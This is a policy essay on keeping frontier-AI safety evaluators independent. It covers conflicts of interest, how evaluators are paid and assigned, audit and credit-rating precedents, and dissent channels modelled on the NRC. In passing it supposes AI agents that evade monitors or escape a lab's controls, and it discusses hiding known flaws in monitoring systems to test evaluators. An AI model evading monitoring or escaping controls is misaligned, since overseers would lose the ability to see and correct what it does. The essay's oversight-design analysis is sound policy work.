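US ethics rules normally keep new federal employees out of specific cases involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can still authorise them to take part. The period is two years if the former employer gave them an exceptional payment of more than $10,000 when they left. Even two years looks short, because the bias among SEC accountants was strongest during their first three to five years.

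Recusal works less well when an evaluator owns shares. An evaluator with Anthropic stock could stay out of Anthropic's evaluation and still gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. An institute should therefore ask its evaluators to sell their shares in every developer. An exception for diversified funds, like the one in US law, would let evaluators keep pensions that include a little Microsoft or Alphabet stock.

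Selling shares in a lab can be expensive for a recruit. Suppose a recruit sells $2 million of shares, invests the money at 7% a year and stays in public service for three years. If the lab's shares rise 30% a year, the recruit ends up about $1.9 million worse off than if they had kept them, which is more than the $1.5 million in salary they give up over the same period. The shares could also fall, in which case the recruit would be better off for having sold. A recruit who has to wait for the lab's permission to sell could start work on subjects that don't involve the lab. The US government can let officials who have to sell postpone their capital gains tax, which makes the rule easier to accept.

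Evaluation organisations have financial interests too. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Unless Anthropic has since sold its stake, one of Goodfire's investors is a rival of the company it assesses. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. This rule might still allow a competitor to hold a minority stake in an evaluator. Bak-Coleman cites a stricter model from American heart-disease guidelines, under which panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote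 on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator with a similar tie could help gather evidence and leave the conclusions to others.

### Would strict rules empty the field?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges sees this as a reason not to trust METR to oversee Anthropic. But the same facts also support the worry that such rules would disqualify too many of the few people qualified to do this work.

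How much these rules restrict staffing depends largely on how broadly they apply. Suppose an institute employs 20 evaluators, including four former employees from each of three labs. If it excludes all 12 because they have worked in the industry, it has eight evaluators left. If it bars them only from evaluating their former employer, it has 16 for each of those labs. Evaluators who leave the institute can still work at other labs if they are barred only from the one they examined, but a bar on the whole industry leaves specialists with few places to go.

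A waiting period after every assignment would also be disproportionate for short assessments. The evaluator in the example already gives up $1.5 million in pay over three years of public service, and a one-year bar would add another $500,000. Some evaluators will accept that for a long posting with real authority, but almost none would accept a year's exclusion after six weeks at OpenAI. It therefore makes sense to apply the waiting period only after a minimum length of service, as the bank rule does.

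Requiring evaluators to step aside from assessing a lab while they discuss a job there burdens the field far less than a cooling-off period. The evaluator keeps their current job, can still move to the lab, and misses only the assessment in which the conflict arises. Evaluation organisations could adopt this rule now, since it doesn't require legislation or a developer's consent.

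## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Rules on jobs and shares deal with an evaluator's personal finances, but the evaluator's employer also needs work. A developer can hire a different organisation next year, and this can influence an evaluation even if nobody mentions it. Losing a contract hurts an organisation in the same way as losing access, and it also puts salaries at risk.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get favourable reports even if every evaluator is completely honest. Suppose four organisations could assess a doubtful safeguard, and each has a 30% chance of sincerely concluding that it is adequate. If someone else picks one at random, the developer has a 30% chance of a favourable report. If the developer can predict from their earlier work how each would judge the safeguard, the chance that at least one would approve it is

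1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

With eight organisations to choose from, the chance rises to 94%. The customer is the company under examination, and it may not want the most thorough report, so having more evaluators may not improve service the way having more sellers does in most markets.

Competition can also change how evaluators behave. An evaluator will attract clients if it becomes known for gentle reports, and it has to charge more if it does careful work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their pollution auditors in a market like this, and economists tested what happened when the factories lost control of the hiring.

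### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

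But the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

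Working with the regulator, the economists moved a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

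Towards the end of the experiment, the same colleges checked plants that had stayed on the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 41% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

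The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where they did not depend on the owner. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants on the new system. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour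 only when its owner expected the regulator to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But they introduced it for everyone on the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Two years may also be too short for auditors and checkers to learn to collude. They tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

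### What would carry over to AI

The finding that probably transfers best to AI is that the same firm reports differently depending on who hires it and who checks its work, because this has little to do with pollution. The remedies are harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and most could do each other's work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide were dedicated safety evaluators of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. These evaluators also specialise. A public body that wanted someone to look for scheming could not sensibly pick a biosecurity group at random, and might find only two or three suitable candidates.

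Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work such as financial audits, where the auditor first has to understand the client's books. A public body could assign an evaluator to an AI developer for three years and then choose a new evaluator.

The other difficulty is repeating a measurement. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney two weeks later, but no instrument can measure whether a model would evade its monitors if it had the chance. The team could still rerun the evaluator's tests on a stored copy of the same model, or read a random sample of the same transcripts. It could also hide known flaws in a copy of the developer's monitoring system and check which ones the evaluator reported. Duflo and colleagues describe a similar idea from economic theory. An evaluator who missed most of the hidden flaws might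 be incompetent rather than lenient, but a regulator would want to know in either case.

### The failure of credit ratings

Fear of losing a good reputation may not be enough to keep the small number of well-known AI evaluators careful. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive. Three agencies dominate the business of judging whether borrowers will repay, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency that rates its bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that depended on risky mortgages and later collapsed.

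Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link such mistakes to the agencies' business interests. Griffin and Tang studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors). At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The gap between the two predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently had people who could see the problem. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

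Despite later reforms, borrowers still choose and pay the credit rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge in advance, which made their fees depend less on the rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some borrowers, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea.

Credit ratings were worth buying partly because financial regulators relied on them. An investor under pressure to hold safe bonds needed bonds with the right rating, whether or not they were safe. A certificate that gave an AI developer legal protection would be valuable for a similar reason, and developers would then gain more from a lenient evaluator than they do with the voluntary reports of 2026.

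### How the evaluators of 2026 get their money

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for their six-week assessment. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices, infrastructure and desks, according to Transluce. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although Transluce still hopes to return for the larger assessment in 2027.

Outside evaluators need some help from OpenAI because they can only run its internal models on its machines. But a developer that pays for an evaluator's computing can also limit it, and an evaluator with too little may have to skip the most demanding tests. The two sides could agree on a fixed amount of computing before the work starts and let the evaluator decide how to use it.

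OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff also gives it some influence over the conclusions, because individuals differ in strictness just as organisations do. Screening people for security is reasonable, but a developer could cite security to reject a known critic. Evaluators could discourage this by publishing how many people a developer rejected and the general reasons it gave.

METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, though it used OpenAI's model free of charge to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Much less is publicly known about how Apollo and Goodfire fund their work at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluation organisations are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

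Philanthropic funding can also have links to the industry. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits. Fortune (2026) reports that its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and current and former frontier lab employees below executive level. Employees who fund scrutiny of their own employer are unlikely to want it to be lenient, but many of them probably own shares in the company. An organisation that audited labs would need to disclose such donations.

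### Laws and bills on private auditors

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar requirement, but that lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The New York case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than most of what has happened inside the labs, because companies lobbied and the rule became weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobbying against the Illinois law.

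Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They turned one part of it into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was still before House committees in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), and Congress had not passed it by the start of December.

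The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of private overseer. An auditor would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. For the largest developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) with a government licence would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
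|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start in 2028 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |
| Developers covered | Annual revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the law's requirements and its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
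| Who hires | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independence rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay may not depend on the result; the report must disclose conflicts | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The IVO must show independence from the industry, disclose its funding and check its staff for conflicts |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) would leave an audit market like Gujarat's largely intact. It forbids a developer from paying more for a good result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. It sets no minimum fee and does not provide for repeat checks. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, so officials would struggle to check an auditor's work.

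Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license IVOs and could withdraw a licence. An IVO would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule is useful because it gives the IVO a reason to put the problems it finds in writing.

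The threat of losing its licence deters an independent verification organisation (IVO) from leniency more when its failures are more likely to be discovered. Suppose that leniency raises an IVO's chance of keeping a client from 80% to 95%, and its chance of losing its licence by one percentage point. Leniency then pays unless the licence is worth at least 15 times as much as that client's business. For an IVO with three similar clients, the licence is worth only about three times as much. If repeat checks by the government raised the added chance of losing the licence to ten percentage points, the threshold would fall to 1.5 times the value of the client's business, and leniency would no longer pay.

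The bill's standard also leaves an IVO a lot of discretion. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a lenient IVO could approve a dangerous model by assuming large benefits.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists two further protections. An IVO could see unredacted records at any time, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. The bill would also override state requirements for frontier audits, so the Illinois audits may never begin if Congress passes it before 2028.

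### Private regulators, insurers and accredited auditors

The idea behind the IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods and can update them faster than a legislature can amend a law.

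Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for the FRONTIER Act by citing that summer's break-ins, which the public learned about because the companies chose to disclose them. They expect steady demand for verification to draw engineers and security researchers out of the labs and into a separate profession. They also compare AI with aviation, where a manufacturer does not decide alone whether its aircraft is fit to fly. The 737 MAX makes that comparison less reassuring, because the FAA had delegated most of the checking to Boeing.

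Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues that the threat of losing a licence will keep competing verifiers honest. That is plausible if the government looks closely at their work, but much less so if it waits for a disaster before looking.

Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, which he calls "private governance", before he joined OpenAI. A developer certified by an approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball doubts that a single government agency would do better, because the companies it regulated could capture it too, and politicians could use it for their own purposes. The records of the New York Fed and the FAA support his doubt. Spreading the work over several private bodies protects the public only if developers cannot choose among them. If one body in five is captured and a public authority assigns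 them at random, a fifth of developers get a compromised certifier. If developers choose, they can all go to the captured one. Companies could also try to influence the official who would have to approve the private bodies.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reviews variations on the idea that states have tried. California's SB 813, which would have offered developers a liability shield, failed in 2026. Connecticut created a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

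The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs), and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators and believe their bad news. Insurers may also invest in safety that benefits everyone. In the institute's example of fire insurance, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection.

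Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover, and better safeguards would halve a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. The safeguards would save society an expected $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million. The insurer could still hire 25 evaluators at $200,000 each with that money, but it would have little reason to insist on safeguards that cost the developer much more than $5 million a year.

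Insurers have the same trouble as inspectors in finding out what a company is doing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers say about their safeguards. An insurer would therefore need access inside the lab, and the law would probably have to guarantee it.

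Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but regulate them more closely. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since 2002. They also define four levels of assurance, so that readers can see how far an auditor relied on the company's word. The best current practice reaches the first level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might gain work from its recommendations. The paper describes several ways to pay auditors but recommends none, because there is little evidence about which ones work.

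### Levies, taxes and public assignment

Governments could pay evaluators through a levy on developers, so that the companies creating the risk bear the cost. A modest rate would be enough. If each of five developers spent $10 billion over three years, the minimum for the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, a levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise about $17 million a year, more than three times the American institute's yearly funding in 2024 and 2025. The version of Illinois's SB 315 that one chamber of the legislature passed includes a similar charge on a small scale. Each large developer would pay a share of the state's costs in running the law, though this would not cover the auditors' fees.

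A levy does not guarantee independence. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it regulated, and lenders could choose it over other regulators. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue, collapsed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one company could easily supply a quarter of an AI levy. The law should set the rate and prevent developers from lowering their bills by switching overseers.

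Funding an evaluator from general taxation removes its financial dependence on the developers. The UK institute had about £66 million a year by early 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, and no lab can reduce that by refusing to renew a contract. But ministers can cut the budget, and they may be tempted to if the institute embarrasses a company they want to attract. Tax funding therefore suits a government that values testing for its own reasons, such as national security. A fixed-rate levy better protects the evaluator's budget if the government loses interest.

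Funding evaluations through a levy or taxation does little good if the developer still picks the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues make this point about Gujarat, where plants could have kept seeking out lenient auditors even if a central pool had paid the auditors. Random assignment is also not enough on its own, because an auditor whose fee is too low to cover the work will still cut corners. A public body would need to both choose the evaluator and set the fee.

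For AI, such a body could keep a list of qualified evaluators, remove those with a conflict of interest, and choose at random from the rest for each assignment. A developer could object to an evaluator on security grounds, but would have to give its reasons to the public body. The developer could even pay the evaluator's fee, provided the body had set it in advance. A shortage of evaluators would limit this system at first, though guaranteed work at a fair price would encourage more organisations to enter the field.

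Until a law creates such a body, developers could commit money to a shared fund for several years at a time and let a board with no ties to them or to the evaluators assign the work. A developer could still refuse access to the evaluator the board chose, but it would have to do so openly.

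## Reporting lines and dissent channels for inspectors

Even a government that chooses its inspectors well and pays them from a fixed levy may fail to act on what they find. Inspectors inside a lab can seldom order fixes themselves, so their findings must pass up a reporting line, the chain of people they answer to, until they reach someone with the power to act. Anyone in that chain can soften a finding or hold it back.

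### From the inspector to the head of government

Suppose an inspector discovers that a lab's monitoring system misses a third of what its AI agents do, and recommends that the lab restrict the agents until it fixes the problem. The team leader, who also manages the relationship with the lab, reads the finding first. The leader will need help from the lab's engineers next week, and may ask the inspector to turn the recommendation into a point for discussion. The agency head sees a summary of the team leader's version and may hold it until the lab has had time to comment.

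The finding then goes to the ministry, where other officials are trying to persuade the same company to build a data centre. Those officials may decide that the minister doesn't need to see it yet. If it reaches the head of government, it may be one line in a long briefing, weighed against the argument that slowing the lab down would help China.

People who revise an inspector's findings could have good reasons. Inspectors sometimes misread logs, and a second reader can catch the mistake. Ministers have to consider jobs and defence as well as safety. But people higher up see only the latest version of a finding, so they can't tell whether someone corrected an error or removed an embarrassment. Beim's review of the New York Fed described layers of vetting that weakened examiners' work, and Carmen Segarra, an examiner there, met resistance from the leader of her own team.

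A developer can also appeal to officials higher up the inspector's reporting line, because its chief executive can telephone the minister and the inspector can't. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, in one case over how well the aircraft's rudder cable was protected from engine debris.

Many findings can be lost or softened on their way up a reporting line, even when the managers are fairly conscientious. If each of four managers has an 80% chance of passing on a serious finding intact, the chance that it reaches the top intact is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With two managers, it is 64%. This calculation assumes that managers act independently, which they don't in practice. If everyone knows that the minister wants good news, the team leader may soften the finding so much that later managers have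 no need to soften it further.

### How nuclear inspectors can dissent

A dissent channel is a formal way for an inspector to record disagreement with superiors and get a reasoned reply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two. Staff can use the non-concurrence process while a document is a draft, and file a differing professional opinion (DPO) once the agency has taken an official position.

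The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* uses an inspection of the Oconee nuclear plant to explain the difference between a non-concurrence and a differing professional opinion (DPO). An inspector on the team who disagreed with the draft report could fill in a non-concurrence form, and the agency would have to respond in writing. If the response was unconvincing, the inspector could then file a DPO against the report. An inspector who had no part in the inspection could also file a DPO.

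The NRC (2023) laid down the DPO procedure in a directive, with a time goal for almost every step.

| Step | Who acts | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a written dissent, normally after trying to settle the matter informally | The employee | – |
| Check that the dissent qualifies | The manager of the dissent programme, with the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Try again for a quick agreement | The programme manager, the employee and the official who will decide | 10 |
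| Set up a panel, normally of three people | The same people and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Investigate and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decide, with written reasons | Usually the head of the office or region that issued the disputed document | 30 |
| Rule on any appeal, which the employee should file within 15 days | The NRC's executive director or its commissioners | 77 |

The steps before an appeal add up to 135 business days, more than six months. The employee can nominate panel members, one of whom should normally serve. Nobody on the panel should have authority over the employee, and the chair normally comes from another office. An employee who wants to stay anonymous to colleagues can ask a manager to submit the dissent for them. The directive forbids harassment and retaliation, and leaves staff free to take safety concerns to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel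 (which protects federal whistleblowers) or Congress.

The procedure is weakest at the decision stage. The panel only advises, and the person who decides usually runs the office that took the disputed position. An office head who has been too lenient with a plant would therefore rule on a complaint about that leniency. The employee can appeal to the executive director, but the director can review the case in any manner and doesn't have to appoint a new panel. Whatever the outcome, the employee must carry out any work that follows from it.

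### Do these channels change anything?

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely use its two formal dissent procedures. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. These numbers don't measure how often a dissenter wins.

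The number of dissents is also a poor measure of whether the channels work. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, points out that it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. There may be few dissents because managers settle disagreements early, or because staff are afraid. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures, but interviewees largely agreed that the agency should keep both even if they never changed a decision, because staff would still get a formal reply that might become public. That is a modest aim for a safety procedure, but a dissent on file before an accident could help investigators afterwards, and a manager who knows this may think harder before overruling someone.

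The evidence that staff fear reprisal is stronger. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the agency's own study of reprisal. In a 2015 staff survey, about 62% of employees were willing to use the dissent procedures and about 15% were not. Of those unwilling, 82% cited fear of negative consequences. About a third of all employees thought that using the procedures harmed a career, and about half didn't know. In a 1994 survey, some respondents called filing a dissent "suicidal to your career".

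Some Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees may have faced reprisal for dissenting. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower performance ratings in the period immediately after a non-concurrence, but could not show that the dissent was the cause. The NRC study found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal. It also found that 77% of staff in 2015 believed it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998.

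Lochbaum (2018), then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, read the same figures much more harshly in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Lochbaum argued that the NRC had intervened at nuclear plants where smaller groups of workers were afraid to raise concerns. An unredacted page that Lochbaum obtained shows that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of DPO filers reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum admits that there may have been only one respondent. The comparison with nuclear plants is the better argument because it judges the NRC by the standard the agency applies to plants.

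A dissent channel is much less useful when inspectors are afraid to use it. In the example of the four readers, suppose that an inspector whose finding has lost its force files a dissent 30% of the time, and that half of these dissents restore the finding. The chance that the finding reaches the top intact rises from 41% to about 50%. If fear cuts the filing rate to 10%, the chance rises only to 44%.

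### Faster dissent

In March 2026 the NRC shortened both procedures. Nuclear News reports that a non-concurrence used to take 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15, while the goal for a DPO fell from 135 to between 11 and 21. Staff who review a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish. The agency will also screen each dissent for its importance to safety and spend less effort on minor ones.

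Pressure for the change came partly from Congress and the White House, which wanted faster licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, had also recommended quicker decisions and "off-ramps" that settle a dissent without escalating it. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough. Two trials of the new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 days, but they are little evidence of whether the agency can review a difficult case thoroughly at that speed. A panel once had 75 days for its report alone, whereas the whole procedure, including the panel's work, now lasts at most 21 days.

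For AI, speed is worth some loss of thoroughness. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks, or about 30 working days, so even the old non-concurrence process would have taken longer. By the end of a 135-day review, the lab might have retired the model. The safety screening is more worrying, because an official could suppress a dissent by rating it unimportant. An AI inspectorate that copied the NRC's new deadlines should have someone outside the disputed chain of command rate dissents.

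### Dissent in other agencies

Harrison compared the NRC's channels with those at other organisations, using a consultancy's 2013 report. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an ombudsman handled dissents, and staff could take a disagreement to the next level of management. A manager who rejected the recommendation had to explain why in a memo. The FDA's staff survey results improved after it made dissenting opinions more visible. The aviation regulator's air traffic arm was much stricter, allowing formal non-concurrence only with management directives and only over serious legal or operational concerns or substantive flaws in the process. Harrison recommended that the NRC adopt an ombudsman and publicise outcomes more, but keep access to its own procedures open.

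The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can send a message to the department's policy planning staff, who normally reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department's rules forbid reprisals. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. No independent panel reviews the messages, and the department's leaders decide whether to reconsider their own policy.

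The State Department has also resisted releasing dissent messages, even to Congress, arguing that diplomats would stop writing candidly. The FDA's experience, however, suggests that visibility encourages dissent. An AI inspectorate could protect candor and keep dissent visible by publishing the number of dissents and their outcomes but withholding the dissenters' names and the developer's secrets.

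### Who controls the American centre

The US testing centre, CAISSI, shows how quickly a reporting line can change. Its staff formally answer to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

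*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was filling in as the centre's director because Chris Fall had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research.

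The leadership then changed again when Cairncross left the White House in November (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Jay Clayton took over the cyber office temporarily while a permanent successor awaited Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton was already Director of National Intelligence and the president's AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. It is unclear whether CAISSI's officials now answer to him. If they do, a finding that an American model is dangerous would go to someone whose job includes maintaining that leadership.

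An informal reporting line can make dissent harder. When a formal superior overrules an inspector, there is usually a document to dispute, but a phone call from the White House may leave no written record, so the inspector might struggle to identify the decision. An acting head who already runs a large agency also has less time to defend a small division's findings than a permanent director would.

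Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Neither report describes anyone changing a finding. If the White House did suppress one, that would be capture only if companies had brought it about.

One real argument for the arrangement is that CAISSI cannot compel a developer to do anything, so its findings matter only if someone powerful acts on them, and nobody in the US government can put more pressure on a lab than the president. A small technical office several levels down in the Commerce Department could be independent but have no influence. Supporters also think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, since its budget is only about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

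### Independence from companies and from politicians

An inspector often needs a minister's help to stand up to a developer. The minister can fund enough staff, ask the legislature for legal powers and refuse to side with the developer when it complains. But a minister who can do all this can also tell the inspector to stop, so relying on the minister for protection against the developer leaves the inspector more exposed to the minister.

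Keeping politicians away can leave an overseer without political allies, and it may then come to rely on the industry for information, support and freedom from conflict. The New York Fed has far more independence from elected politicians than CAISSI does, yet Beim found it timid towards the banks.

Concentrating control at the top also makes lobbying simpler. A developer might have to win over many inspectors and several commissioners to get lenient treatment from a large, independent agency. If the White House controls the findings, the developer has to persuade only a few people there. A president could also be unfairly harsh on a lab that has fallen out of favour, which would please its rivals.

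Formal independence protects a regulator less than it appears to. Congress made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) independent and gave its commissioners fixed terms. But an executive order of February 2025 required independent agencies to submit important rules to a White House office for review. Reviews of the NRC's rules have taken 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). In June 2025, President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner. The reviews cover rules and guidance, not inspectors' findings about particular plants, but commissioners who saw a colleague dismissed may still be more careful about findings that would annoy the president.

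The British government put its AI institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. This gives the institute a short route to ministers and helps to explain why it has so much more money than CAISI. But it also means that findings go up through civil servants to a minister who may be negotiating over investment with the developer whose models were tested. Parliament has not established the institute in statute, so a government could change its leadership, purpose or place in Whitehall without a vote. The institute's technical reputation would make such a change embarrassing, but that protects it less than a statute would.

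### Routes around the hierarchy

An inspector whose superiors won't listen can go to someone outside the chain of command. In the United States, most federal employees can report wrongdoing to an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within but doesn't answer to the managers responsible for the problem. CAISI's staff can go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, but the White House doesn't have one. If the plan reported in October permanently transfers officials' jobs to the White House, rather than just changing where they work, it could put them outside the Commerce inspector general's jurisdiction.

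Inspectors general are good at establishing whether a manager broke a rule or punished an employee. They are less suited to deciding whether a model is dangerous, and would probably have to borrow experts, perhaps from the agency they were investigating. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025, and removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel the following month.

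US whistleblower law protects federal employees who disclose evidence of a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An inspector who reported that a lab's agents could escape its controls would probably qualify. An inspector who complained that the agency head had chosen too mild a word in a report might not, because the law generally excludes disagreements over lawful policy decisions. Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. An inspector could lose it by revealing a developer's trade secrets to the press, but the law protects confidential disclosures to an inspector general or the Special Counsel more broadly.

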